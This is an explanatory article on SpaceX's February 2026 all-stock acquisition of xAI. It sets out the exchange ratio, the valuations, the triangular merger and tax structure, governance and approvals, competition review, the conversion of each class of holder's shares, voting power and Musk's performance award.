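# The SpaceX–xAI merger of February 2026: its terms and its place as the largest merger on record

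## What did SpaceX and xAI agree in February 2026?

On 2 February 2026 the American rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI, the artificial-intelligence company behind the Grok models and the owner of the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX paid almost entirely in new shares, giving 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The data company LSEG ranks it as the largest merger on record, ahead of Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026).

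Both companies were private at the time. Most of the figures came from unnamed sources, and SpaceX confirmed the per-share terms only later, in its IPO documents.

### The two companies

Musk founded SpaceX, whose legal name is Space Exploration Technologies Corp., in 2002. It builds the Falcon rockets, whose boosters it lands and reuses, and is developing a larger rocket, Starship. Most of its income comes from Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites in low orbit that had about 10.3 million internet subscribers at the end of March 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the share offering, the satellite business had revenue of $11.4 billion and an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The rocket business had revenue of $4.1 billion and an operating loss of $657 million after spending $3 billion on Starship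 research.

xAI is much younger. Musk started it in 2023 to build Grok, a family of large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text), which it trains in data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. On 28 March 2025 it bought X, the former Twitter and another Musk company, through a share swap, so SpaceX acquired the social network along with the AI laboratory. Together the two brought in $3.2 billion in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion from operations, which is more than the satellite business earned. They also needed $12.7 billion of capital spending, against $8 billion for rockets and satellites combined. The business has since changed its name and now trades as SpaceXSI.

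Musk, SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, signed the merger agreement as xAI's president, while Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, signed for SpaceX. In its accounts, SpaceX treats the two as companies under common control, meaning that the same person controls both. Most of Musk's power at SpaceX comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after the June offering.

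### From the first reports to the stock market

Reuters reported on 29 January that SpaceX and xAI were discussing a merger, according to a later Reuters story that LexisNexis (2026) reproduces. Their contract, SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), is dated Saturday, 31 January. It set completion for Monday, 2 February, and the merger took effect that day. Large acquisitions commonly take months to go from signing to completion, but this one took two days.

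On 4 May SpaceX split its common stock five for one. Each new share was worth a fifth of an old one, so the split changed per-share figures but not the value of anyone's holding. SpaceX then filed its registration statement, which a company must submit to the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* dates the first version to 20 May and the amendments to 1 and 3 June. On 11 June SpaceX announced an offering price of $135 a share in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 12 June. The shares opened at $150 and closed at $160.95, according to the Space Foundation (2026).

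The merger valued a SpaceX share at $526.59 before the split, equivalent to about $105.32 after it. The offering price of $135 was therefore about 28% higher than the merger price. Without adjusting for the split, it would appear to be about three-quarters lower.

| | Pre-split | Post-split |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX shares for one xAI share | 0.1433 | 0.7165 |
| Merger price of one SpaceX share | $526.59 | about $105.32 |
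| June offering price of one SpaceX share | equivalent to $675 | $135 |
| Cash price of one xAI share | $75.46 | $75.46 |

The cash price is the same in both columns because it is per xAI share, and SpaceX split only its own stock.

### What an xAI share turned into

SpaceX's merger with xAI was an all-stock deal, except that current and former xAI staff could choose cash for some of their holdings. In an all-stock merger, the buyer pays with new shares of its own. The sellers become part-owners of the enlarged company, and their gain or loss depends on how the buyer's shares perform afterwards.

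The exchange ratio is the number of the buyer's shares that a seller gets for each share given up. Here it was 0.1433, or roughly one SpaceX share for every seven of xAI. A holder of 1,000 xAI shares was therefore due 143.3 SpaceX shares. The agreement ruled out fractions and rounded each holder's total up, so the holder received 144. In May the split turned those 144 shares into 720. (Multiplying the original 1,000 by the post-split ratio of 0.7165 gives 716.5, a little less, because the rounding had already happened in February.)

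Press reports gave three separate figures for the deal: the ratio of 0.1433, the cash price of $75.46 for an xAI share, and a merger price of about $527 for a SpaceX share. They amount to a single fact. If a SpaceX share is worth $526.59 and an xAI share $75.46, then one xAI share is worth

$75.46 ÷ $526.59 = 0.1433

of a SpaceX share. Any two of the numbers fix the third. In the example, 143.3 SpaceX shares at the merger price come to $75,460, which is also what 1,000 xAI shares would have fetched at the cash price. On the day of the merger, then, the two forms of payment were worth the same on paper, apart from the small gain from rounding. They stopped being equal as soon as the value of SpaceX shares moved.

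The deal valued xAI at a quarter of SpaceX, even though each xAI share converted into only 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The ratio is lower than a quarter because xAI had about 1.7 shares for every SpaceX share, so each one represented a smaller fraction of the company.

### What the $1 trillion and the $250 billion measure

Anyone can calculate a listed company's market value by multiplying its current share price by its number of shares. A private company has no exchange price, so its valuation usually comes from the most recent sale of its shares, either in a funding round, when investors put in new money, or in a sale by employees and other insiders. The buyers may take only a small part of the company, but the price they pay is used to value all of it. Dawn notes that SpaceX's previous valuation, $800 billion, came from an insider share sale.

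The February valuations came from a contract between two companies with the same controlling owner, and the merger did not require any outside investor to buy shares at $526.59. The valuations were therefore terms of the deal, like the exchange ratio, and not an independent test of what either business was worth. That does not make the price wrong, and the stock market price later rose well above it.

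Both totals are best read as equity value, the worth of all of a company's shares. Enterprise value, which also often appears in merger reports, adds debt to equity value and subtracts cash.

The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. Besides its shares in issue, a company has usually promised more, mainly to staff through options (rights to buy shares at a set price) and stock awards that they receive over time. A fully diluted count includes both the shares in issue and those promised. The agreement lists about 3.19 billion xAI shares in issue on 30 January 2026. Roughly 149 million more could come from options, stock awards, warrants and shares that Series E investors had agreed to buy but had not yet received. At $75.46 each, the shares in issue are worth $241 billion and the fully diluted total is $252 billion. The reported $250 billion evidently rounds the fully diluted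 total.

The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so former xAI holders had 20% of the combined company and existing SpaceX holders had 80%. At $526.59 per share, SpaceX's $1 trillion corresponds to about 1.9 billion pre-split shares and xAI's $250 billion to about 475 million new ones, which is also a fifth of the combined total.

That 80/20 split is approximate. It measures value rather than votes, and it includes awards that may never become shares. xAI holders who took cash dropped out of the 20%, and the public offering in June diluted everyone a little by adding 555.6 million post-split shares. Musk belonged to both groups.

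### Which terms came from whom

SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI in a statement on its website signed by Musk (Bloomberg, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The statement gave few figures. Musk gave data centres in space as the reason for the purchase, estimating that within two to three years orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI computing (reprinted in Forrester, *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, 2026).

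The reported price came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg attributed the $1 trillion and $250 billion valuations to people familiar with the matter, some of whom also described a memo that gave employees the combined figure. On the day of the deal, Wang's Reuters story, *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, gave the exchange ratio and the cash price, citing one unnamed person who was at first the only public source for both. A different unnamed person told Reuters that the combined company would price its shares at about $527. SpaceX, xAI and Musk did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment, according to KSL's version of the Reuters story, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

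The one piece of written evidence in those first days was an email to staff that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* relied on it to report that employees could sell their xAI shares back to the company instead of swapping them. An internal email is better evidence than an anonymous remark, but SpaceX had not chosen to publish it.

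The offering documents confirmed most of these terms. SpaceX attached the merger agreement to its registration statement, and the agreement contains the same ratio of 0.1433 and cash price of $75.46 that Wang's source had given. The notes to the accounts in the June prospectus repeat both figures. The agreement also gives the merger price, $526.59 a share, in a provision on tax. Staff owed tax on stock awards that paid out at the merger, and SpaceX could withhold some of their shares at that price to cover it.

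The early reports described the cash option too narrowly. Wang's source had said it was for "some xAI executives", but the agreement offered it to current and former employees, contractors, consultants and directors, and excluded Musk by name. The agreement sets its terms per share, so the $1 trillion and $250 billion totals still come from the unnamed people and the staff memo. For xAI, though, multiplying the filed share count by the cash price gives very nearly $250 billion.

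## How was the merger carried out in law?

SpaceX merged with xAI indirectly, through two new companies it formed in Nevada. On 2 February, the first company merged into xAI, and xAI then merged into the second. This left the xAI business in X.AI Holdings LLC, which SpaceX wholly owns.

### Two mergers in one day

The merger agreement, which SpaceX filed as Exhibit 2.1 to its registration statement, has four parties. The buyer is SpaceX, a Texas corporation, and the target is X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation that was the parent of the Grok and X businesses. The other two, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, were shells that SpaceX set up for the deal. According to The D&O Diary's article *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), public records show that the shells were formed on 21 January. That was eight days before Reuters reported the merger talks. The article calls Musk the majority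 shareholder of both shells, but under the agreement SpaceX owned them outright, so Musk controlled them only through SpaceX.

In the first merger, K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into xAI and ceased to exist. At that moment, xAI's shareholders lost their xAI shares and gained a right to SpaceX shares or, in some cases, cash. K2's shares became new xAI shares, all held by SpaceX, which made SpaceX xAI's only shareholder.

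In the second merger, which followed immediately, xAI merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the shell survived, and it was renamed X.AI Holdings LLC. Nobody received payment for this merger because SpaceX already owned both companies. Each merger took effect once the companies filed articles of merger with Nevada's Secretary of State.

### Why buyers use a subsidiary

Lawyers call this a triangular merger because it involves three companies: the buyer, its subsidiary and the target. In a direct merger, the buyer absorbs the target and takes over its debts, contracts and lawsuits, whereas in a triangular merger these stay in the subsidiary. If the target survives, as xAI did in the first step, the merger is called a "reverse" triangular merger.

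The triangular structure protected SpaceX from xAI's legal troubles, which included a European investigation into sexualised fake images made with Grok. It also reduced the risk from xAI's billions of dollars of debt. Bond contracts often let lenders demand repayment when control of the borrower changes, and people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the structure avoided this (*The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, 2026). Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, pointed out that the bond terms made an exception for Musk and his affiliates, which presumably included SpaceX. A direct merger might therefore have been safe too, but the triangular structure removed the doubt.

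The protection has limits, since a parent can still choose to take on its subsidiary's obligations. xAI leases computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, under three contracts that require total payments of about $20.2 billion. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, either the parent company or one of its subsidiaries guarantees those payments. Plaintiffs can also name the parent in a lawsuit, as Baltimore did on 24 March when it sued SpaceX along with X and xAI companies over Grok's images. SpaceX's shareholders also remain exposed to losses inside the subsidiary, since they own it through SpaceX. At the end of March the group had set aside $399 million for probable litigation losses.

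### The tax treatment

Under American tax law, swapping shares in one company for shares in another normally counts as a sale, and the holder owes tax on any gain. Section 368(a) of the tax code makes an exception for certain "reorganisations", where holders can put off the tax until they sell the new shares. For example, an investor who had paid $20,000 for 1,000 xAI shares would have received SpaceX shares worth $75,460 in the merger, a gain of $55,460. If the merger qualifies as a reorganisation, the investor owes no tax on that gain until selling the SpaceX shares.

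The need to qualify explains the second merger. Before the agreement became public, TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* compared three ways in which the deal could have been tax-free:

- **A pure share exchange.** SpaceX could pay only in its own voting stock. The cash offer to xAI staff made this risky, because the exemption could fail if SpaceX's money paid for even one employee's shares.
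- **A reverse triangular merger alone.** Holders would have to give up control of xAI, generally 80% of it, for SpaceX voting stock. xAI would also have to keep "substantially all" of its property. A common benchmark is 70% of gross assets and 90% of net assets, and a company with heavy debts can miss the second figure if it pays out much cash.
- **Two mergers treated as one.** Under Revenue Ruling 2001-46, a published position of the American tax authority, the two steps can count as a single merger of the target into the buyer. Up to 60% of the payment can then take a form other than stock, and non-voting stock is acceptable.

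TaxProf Blog correctly judged the third ruling the best fit, as the agreement cites it by number. Tax law can disregard a limited liability company with a single owner, so xAI merged into SpaceX itself for tax purposes, although X.AI Holdings LLC is still a separate company for creditors.

Both sides promised to use "reasonable best efforts" to secure this tax treatment and to report the merger accordingly, but the tax authority could still disagree. The agreement did not require a legal opinion that the treatment would hold before the merger could close.

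xAI's past losses may bring a further benefit. A company can often set old losses against later profits, but section 382 of the tax code restricts this when ownership shifts by more than 50 percentage points. TaxProf Blog suggests that Musk's large stakes in both companies may have kept the shift below that threshold, although a separate rule could still limit the use of xAI's earlier losses against SpaceX's income. SpaceX is not counting on much benefit, and at the end of March it still assigned no value in its accounts to most of its American deferred tax assets, which include unused losses.

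### How the deal closed in two days

In the merger agreement, each company vouched only for its legal existence, its share count, its authority to sign and a few related points. Neither gave assurances about its accounts, taxes, patents or lawsuits, which buyers of private companies usually demand. The assurances they did give expired at completion, and the agreement has no section on compensation if one proved false. SpaceX therefore had little protection under the contract if xAI's condition was worse than expected. Musk controlled both companies, so a claim by one against the other was unlikely anyway.

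The conditions for completion were also light. Both groups of shareholders had to approve, and no law or court order could block the merger. Each side's promises had to remain materially true, and neither business could have suffered a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to its operations or finances. Shareholder suits alleging a breach of duty in the merger did not count as such harm, so neither company could withdraw because of one. xAI also had to supply a routine tax certificate about its property holdings. The companies could end the agreement only by mutual consent.

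The merger could be completed quickly because SpaceX was paying mainly in new shares and needed no outside financing. The agreement did not make completion conditional on regulatory approval or call for a shareholder meeting. Its section on dissenters refers to holders who had not "consented" to the merger. This suggests that the companies collected written consents, which a controlling shareholder can sign in a day.

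### Who approved it

The agreement refers to xAI's board as its "sole director". According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk sat on that board until the acquisition, so he must have been that director. He therefore decided on xAI's behalf that the terms were fair to its shareholders and recommended that they accept them.

SpaceX's directors approved the merger unanimously. Musk also chaired that board, and the agreement does not record that he or anyone else abstained. Gracias was also a director, and his firm was already leasing equipment to xAI. The June prospectus lists four other directors who were on the board by then: Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, Donald Harrison of Google, and the investors Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. SpaceX later classed Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek as independent under stock exchange rules, but that does not settle whether they were independent of Musk. Jurvetson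 had spent 11 years on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and Nosek, like Musk, was a co-founder of PayPal.

The merger also needed a majority of the votes at SpaceX and at xAI, plus a majority of the votes held by xAI's preferred shareholders. The agreement did not require a separate vote of shareholders other than the controlling one, which companies sometimes add in such deals. The preferred shareholders' vote gave outside investors some say, though how much is unclear. More than a third of the preferred shares were Series A, a class with extra votes, and the agreement does not identify the Series A holders or give vote counts. Musk held about 85% of SpaceX's votes on 1 May, three months after the merger.

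Two other safeguards are common when one person is on both sides of a deal. A special committee of directors with no stake in the outcome can negotiate for the company, and an investment bank can give a written opinion on whether the price is fair (a fairness opinion). The agreement mentions neither, but that is weak evidence that they were absent, since a merger contract need not describe how a board reached its decision. TaxProf Blog, however, states that there were no fairness opinions and that the companies did not consult all their investors. SpaceX adopted a written policy for reviewing deals with insiders only in connection with its June share offering.

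The law firm Gibson Dunn & Crutcher advised SpaceX, and Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Lawyers can make sure that a contract is sound, but they do not normally judge the price.

The D&O Diary, citing the columnist Matt Levine, argues that if the companies had been public, they would ordinarily have used a committee and obtained fairness opinions. SpaceX did form a special committee later in 2026 to consider a combination with Tesla, a listed company that set up its own committee, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

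State law affects how easily shareholders can challenge such a deal. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, often apply a test called "entire fairness", which examines both the price and how the parties reached it. Nevada law instead presumes that directors acted properly, and generally holds them personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. The D&O Diary suggests that routing approvals through the Nevada shells could reduce Musk's legal risk. But the shells probably made little difference, since xAI was already a Nevada company and SpaceX remained a Texas one. Nevada also presumes that a controlling shareholder did nothing wrong if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal, but xAI could not form such a committee because Musk was its only director.

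xAI shareholders who had not consented could refuse the merger terms and demand the "fair value" of their shares in cash. Americans call these appraisal or dissenters' rights. The new subsidiary had 10 days after the first merger to send shareholders the required notice. If a holder and the company could not agree on a value, Nevada law provided a procedure for setting one. A holder who missed a step went back to the ordinary merger terms. For an outside investor, who could not choose the $75.46, this was the only way to get cash out of the merger itself. The agreement gave SpaceX's own shareholders no similar right. No appraisal case appears among the significant legal matters in the June prospectus.

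### Competition review and Tesla's shares

American law requires companies to report large acquisitions to the competition authorities and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. Deals are exempt if the buyer and the target already have the same ultimate owner, generally someone with at least half the votes in each. The reasoning is that such a deal does not remove a competitor, because one person already controls both businesses.

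Musk's control of SpaceX and xAI seems to fit that exemption, and the two days between signing and completion were too short for an ordinary waiting period, although neither the agreement nor the prospectus states that the companies relied on the exemption. The agreement lists approvals and filings that might apply under competition law, foreign-investment law and the security rules for defence contractors, but does not specify which did.

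Tesla's stake needed its own review. Tesla had invested in xAI shortly before the merger and was due SpaceX shares in exchange. The stake was well above the $133.9 million filing threshold, and the exemption for companies with the same owner would not cover it because Musk owns only about 20% of Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission notices dated 11 March list Tesla as the buyer and Musk as the seller. Munene reports in *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* that the waiting period ended early.

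SpaceX says the review ended on 12 March. It then issued Tesla 19.0 million post-split Class A shares, worth about $2 billion at the merger price. These were new shares, not part of Musk's own holding. The notices probably name Musk because they identify the person who ultimately controls the company whose shares are being acquired.

### Lawsuits over the merger

The June prospectus lists no shareholder suit over the merger in its account of significant litigation. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) does not mention one either in its summary of the company's first quarterly report, published in August. A smaller case could exist without appearing in either source.

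The closest thing to a challenge was a complaint about disclosure. In June, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group objected that SpaceX's offering documents left out the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group argued that the departures should have prompted SpaceX to re-examine the value of xAI's assets, but it did not file a lawsuit.

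Anyone who sues may have to do so in Texas. The merger agreement requires disputes to be heard without a jury in the Texas Business Court in Dallas County, although ordinary shareholders did not sign the agreement. SpaceX's rules for its public shareholders also direct disputes to that court or to private arbitration, and they prohibit class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers expect investors to contest those rules, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

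A dispute at Tesla offers some guidance on whether courts elsewhere will respect such rules. On 13 April a Delaware judge dismissed three suits over Musk's conduct at Tesla because its shareholders had voted to send such cases to Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court a month later (Price, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*, 2026).

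## What did each kind of xAI holder receive?

Every xAI share, whatever its class, converted into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Investors who paid $1 a share in xAI's first funding round therefore received as much SpaceX stock per share as those who paid $75.46 in its last. The classes differed in how many votes the new shares carried and, for staff, in how soon the shares vested.

### The conversion by class

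The merger agreement that SpaceX filed sorts xAI's stock into "high vote" and "low vote". The high-vote stock was Series A preferred and Class B common, and it became SpaceX Class B, with ten votes a share. All the rest became Class A, with one vote. (Outside investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which give them a prior claim on the money if the company is sold or wound up. Founders and staff mostly hold common shares, which have no such claim.)

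| xAI holding | Number on 30 January 2026 | What each one became, pre-split |
|---|---|---|
| Series A preferred | 750.0 million | 0.1433 of a Class B share |
| Series A-1 preferred | none in issue | 0.1433 of a Class A share |
| Series B, C, D and E preferred | 1,291.0 million | 0.1433 of a Class A share |
| Class A common | 1,019.0 million | 0.1433 of a Class A share |
| Class B common | 123.9 million | 0.1433 of a Class B share |
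| Limited Voting common | 7.1 million | 0.1433 of a Class A share |
| Options | 31.0 million | an option on 0.1433 of a Class A or B share, with the exercise price divided by 0.1433 |
| Stock units, vested | 82.5 million, including unvested | 0.1433 of a Class A or B share |
| Stock units, unvested | counted in the row above | 0.1433 of a SpaceX stock unit |
| Restricted stock | 44.7 million, counted in the common shares | 0.1433 of a restricted Class A or B share |
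| Customers' warrants | 54,705 | 0.1433 of a Class A share, vested at once |
| Series E shares agreed but not yet issued | 35.1 million | the right to buy 0.1433 of a Class A share |
| xAI shares owned by SpaceX | about 54.7 million, counted in Series D | nothing |

After the May split, every 0.1433 in the table became 0.7165. Current and former staff other than Musk could also choose $75.46 in cash for some of their shares and vested awards.

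xAI's staff did better on votes than SpaceX's own. Most SpaceX employees' options and stock awards were for Class C shares, which had no vote until SpaceX turned them into Class A shares for the June offering. xAI's people received Class A or Class B from the start.

Holders with electronic records did not have to send anything to get their new shares. Those with paper certificates had to return them with a signed form. Any shares still unclaimed after seven years go back to SpaceX.

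### Rounding and cancelled shares

Rounding each holder's total up to a whole number of SpaceX shares added less than one share, so it mattered only to the smallest holders. For example, someone with one xAI share, worth $75.46, was due one SpaceX share, worth $526.59.

For xAI options, SpaceX rounded the number of shares down and the exercise price up to the next cent, because US tax law can treat an option that gains value in a merger as a new grant, with worse tax consequences for the employee.

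SpaceX already owned part of xAI before the merger, having contributed $2 billion to an earlier round, as Teslarati notes. Judging by the share counts, it held about 54.7 million Series D shares, which would have cost almost exactly $2 billion at the Series D price of $36.56. The merger cancelled those shares without payment. To convert them, SpaceX would have had to issue some 39 million post-split shares to itself. The stake had doubled on paper to $4.1 billion by then, but SpaceX lost nothing by the cancellation because it now owned all of xAI.

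### What preferred holders gave up

All of xAI's preferred holders became common shareholders of SpaceX and lost the special rights attached to their old shares.

The main one was the liquidation preference. If xAI were wound up or sold, a preferred holder could take back the original price of the shares before common holders received anything, or share in the proceeds as a common holder if that paid more. By the end of January these claims came to about $37 billion, leaving out SpaceX's own shares. How much the protection was worth depended on the price an investor had paid:

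| Series | Original price per share | Merger value per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $75.46 | 75 |
| B | $11.97 | $75.46 | 6.3 |
| C | $21.65 | $75.46 | 3.5 |
| D | $36.56 | $75.46 | 2.1 |
| E | $75.46 | $75.46 | 1.0 |

The preference was almost worthless to Series A investors, because xAI would have had to lose nearly all its value before they needed it. It mattered more to Series E investors, who had bought only weeks earlier at the full price. If someone had later bought xAI for $100 billion, an equal split would have paid about $31 a share, but a Series E holder could have claimed $75.46 first. After the merger, that investor would share any fall in SpaceX's value with the other shareholders.

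The preference may also help explain the price. xAI's terms could treat a change of control as a liquidation, which would have entitled Series E holders to at least $75.46 a share. The merger gave them exactly that amount in SpaceX stock. At any lower price, they could have argued they were due more than the common ratio.

The preferred holders' other rights were less valuable. They came first for dividends of about 5% of the original price each year, but only if the board declared them, which it never did. They could also convert their stock into a larger number of common shares if xAI later sold stock on terms that diluted them.

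Until the June offering, the former xAI investors also ranked behind SpaceX's own preferred shareholders, whose claims totalled about $6.5 billion. Those claims were small relative to the company's $1.25 trillion valuation, and the preferred shares were due to convert into common stock at the offering. xAI's preferred holders would have lost their preference in a similar way if xAI had gone public on its own. In exchange for giving it up in the merger, they got a share of a larger group with a profitable satellite business. At the offering price of $135, the SpaceX stock that replaced one Series E share was worth about $97, so they had not needed the preference's protection up to that point.

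### Options, stock units and warrants

SpaceX took over xAI's staff share plans and kept their vesting terms, which set how long someone must work before owning an award outright. An employee whose award was due to vest over four years at xAI stayed on that schedule after the merger.

Take an employee with 10,000 xAI options at an exercise price of $20, a figure chosen for illustration. Multiplying by 0.1433 gives 1,433 SpaceX options. Dividing $20 by 0.1433 gives $139.567, which rounds up to $139.57. The paper gain before and after was:

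- **At xAI:** 10,000 × ($75.46 − $20.00) = $554,600
- **At SpaceX:** 1,433 × ($526.59 − $139.57) = $554,600, less 34 cents from rounding

The higher exercise price offsets the higher value of a SpaceX share, so it is not a loss to the holder. The May split turned the holding into 7,165 options with an exercise price of about $27.91 each. At the June offering price, the gain on these options was about $767,000, 38% more than in February. The shares had risen by only 28%, but the gain grew faster because the exercise price stayed fixed.

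A stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has worked long enough, with no exercise price. Holders of vested units who did not choose cash were due to receive their SpaceX shares by 27 February, minus those withheld for tax unless they paid the tax in cash by 25 February. Unvested units became SpaceX units and continued to vest.

Restricted stock is shares that an employee already holds but can lose by leaving early. Nearly all of xAI's restricted stock was Class B common, so it became restricted Class B stock at SpaceX. American employees can elect to pay tax on such shares when they receive them rather than when the shares vest. Anyone who had done this at xAI had to file a new election within 30 days of the merger.

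The warrants were tiny by comparison, covering 54,705 xAI shares worth about $4.1 million at the merger price. xAI had granted them to customers, letting them buy shares at a nominal price. The warrants vested as payments were made under a related contract. They would have expired in 2035, but the merger triggered a clause that exercised them all at once, including the unvested portion.

### Tesla's $2 billion

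Tesla agreed on 16 January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI's Series E, on the same market terms as other investors, according to the company statement that Teslarati quotes. The purchase still needed regulatory approval when SpaceX bought xAI 17 days later, so Tesla had a contract to buy xAI shares but did not yet own any.

The merger agreement covered this case. Anyone who had agreed to buy Series E shares but had not yet received them could buy SpaceX Class A shares at the usual ratio, provided they still paid the full cash price. Tesla's position works out as follows:

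- $2 billion ÷ $75.46 = 26,504,108 xAI shares
- 26,504,108 × 0.1433 = 3,798,039 pre-split SpaceX shares, rounded up
- 3,798,039 × 5 = 18,990,195 post-split shares

The result exactly matches the holding that SpaceX reported for Tesla on 1 May. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) quotes the May registration statement, which gave the stake as 3.8 million pre-split shares, while the June version gives it as 19.0 million post-split shares.

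Tesla had agreed to buy preferred stock in xAI but ended up with common stock in SpaceX, now a rocket, satellite and AI group. It never held the liquidation preference it had contracted for. Its stake is less than 1% of SpaceX's Class A shares and carries almost no voting power. At the offering price, the stake was worth $2.56 billion, a paper gain of about 28%.

The agreement counts 35.1 million Series E shares as promised but not yet issued. Tesla had agreed to buy 26.5 million of them. The remaining 8.6 million come to $650 million at the Series E price, and the agreement does not identify who had agreed to buy them.

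### From X to xAI to SpaceX

The owners of X became SpaceX shareholders in two steps, first through xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 and then through SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026. The 2025 purchase valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025). Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* (2025) gives xAI's value as $80 billion and the debt left over from the Twitter purchase as $12 billion. On those values, X's owners received about 29% of the equity in the combined xAI and X.

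Each X share became 2.776 xAI shares of the same class, with any fraction rounded down. A holder of 1,000 X shares who kept everything would have owned:

| Date | Holding |
|---|---|
| Before 28 March 2025 | 1,000 X shares |
| After the X merger | 2,776 xAI shares |
| After the SpaceX merger | 398 SpaceX shares, pre-split |
| After the May split | 1,990 SpaceX shares, post-split |

One X share became almost exactly two post-split SpaceX shares. The 1,990 shares were worth about $210,000 at the merger price and $268,650 at the offering price. A holder of X's Class B shares received xAI Class B shares in the first merger and SpaceX Class B shares in the second, keeping stronger voting rights throughout.

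X employees' stock units were converted in the same way. In March 2023 the company had given all its employees units that would pay out only if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. It dropped that condition in 2025, at an accounting cost of $588 million. At the first merger, each outstanding X unit became a unit for 2.776 xAI shares.

Investors who had helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022 did well from the two mergers. In mid-May 2026, before SpaceX had set its offering price, Bloomberg's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) estimated that backers such as Larry Ellison and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz stood to make a return of nearly 200% on their equity. The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his Kingdom Holding Company had kept $1.89 billion of Twitter shares invested in the buyout, according to Fortune (2022). If they kept the whole stake and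 earned the same return, it would have been worth more than $5 billion.

### What the new Class B shares did to voting power

SpaceX issued 608.4 million post-split Class B shares and about 1.6 billion Class A shares in the merger. Holders of xAI's Series A preferred stock received about 537 million of the Class B shares, and most of the rest went to holders of xAI's Class B common stock.

The Class B shares made up a little over a quarter of the new stock but carried about 79% of its votes, 6.1 billion compared with 1.6 billion for Class A. xAI's Series A shares had also carried ten votes each, so their holders kept their voting advantage over other xAI investors.

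Former xAI holders received an estimated 18% of SpaceX's shares in issue but only about 13% of the votes, based on the share counts in the merger agreement. Before the merger, SpaceX's stock carried about 53 billion votes on a post-split basis, counting preferred shares as already converted. The new shares added 7.7 billion votes. The 18% is lower than xAI holders' 20% of the deal's value mainly because the share count includes 1 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but may never earn. If SpaceX had paid entirely in Class A shares, xAI's holders would have had only about 4% of the votes.

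The merger slightly reduced the ten-vote stock's total share of votes, from about 91% to just under 90%, because SpaceX had a higher proportion of that stock than xAI did. Control of the company did not change hands.

SpaceX has not published how many of the new Class B shares went to Musk, but he certainly received some. On 1 May his trusts held about 3.92 billion Class B shares, excluding his performance awards. Before the merger, only about 3.82 billion existed in total on the same basis, including preferred shares that could convert into Class B.

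Class B and Class A shares have the same claim to dividends and to the company's assets. Under the charter for the June offering, Class B holders alone elect just over half the board and can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. An outside investor who received Class B shares cannot normally sell those powers, because the shares convert to Class A on almost any transfer. SpaceX can issue more Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

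### Musk's performance award

xAI had granted Musk a performance award on 26 November 2025, about two months before the merger. It had 12 stages, each tied to a valuation of xAI, from $213 billion up to $1.313 trillion. At each stage he would receive shares worth 1% of the company, provided that xAI had also raised at least $2 billion from investors and he still worked there.

SpaceX took over Musk's xAI award and rescaled it. Since xAI made up a fifth of the combined company, the valuation targets rose fivefold, to between $1.065 trillion and $6.565 trillion, and each payment fell from 1% of xAI to 0.2% of SpaceX. At each target, the payment was worth the same in dollars as before. But the targets now applied to the value of the whole group, so growth in Starlink or the rocket business could also earn Musk an award originally tied to xAI's value.

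xAI had reached the first target before the merger, and Musk received 25.2 million post-split Class A shares for it, worth about $2.65 billion at the merger price. He did not keep them. On 23 March SpaceX cancelled both those shares and the rest of the award, and gave him 302.1 million restricted Class B shares in their place.

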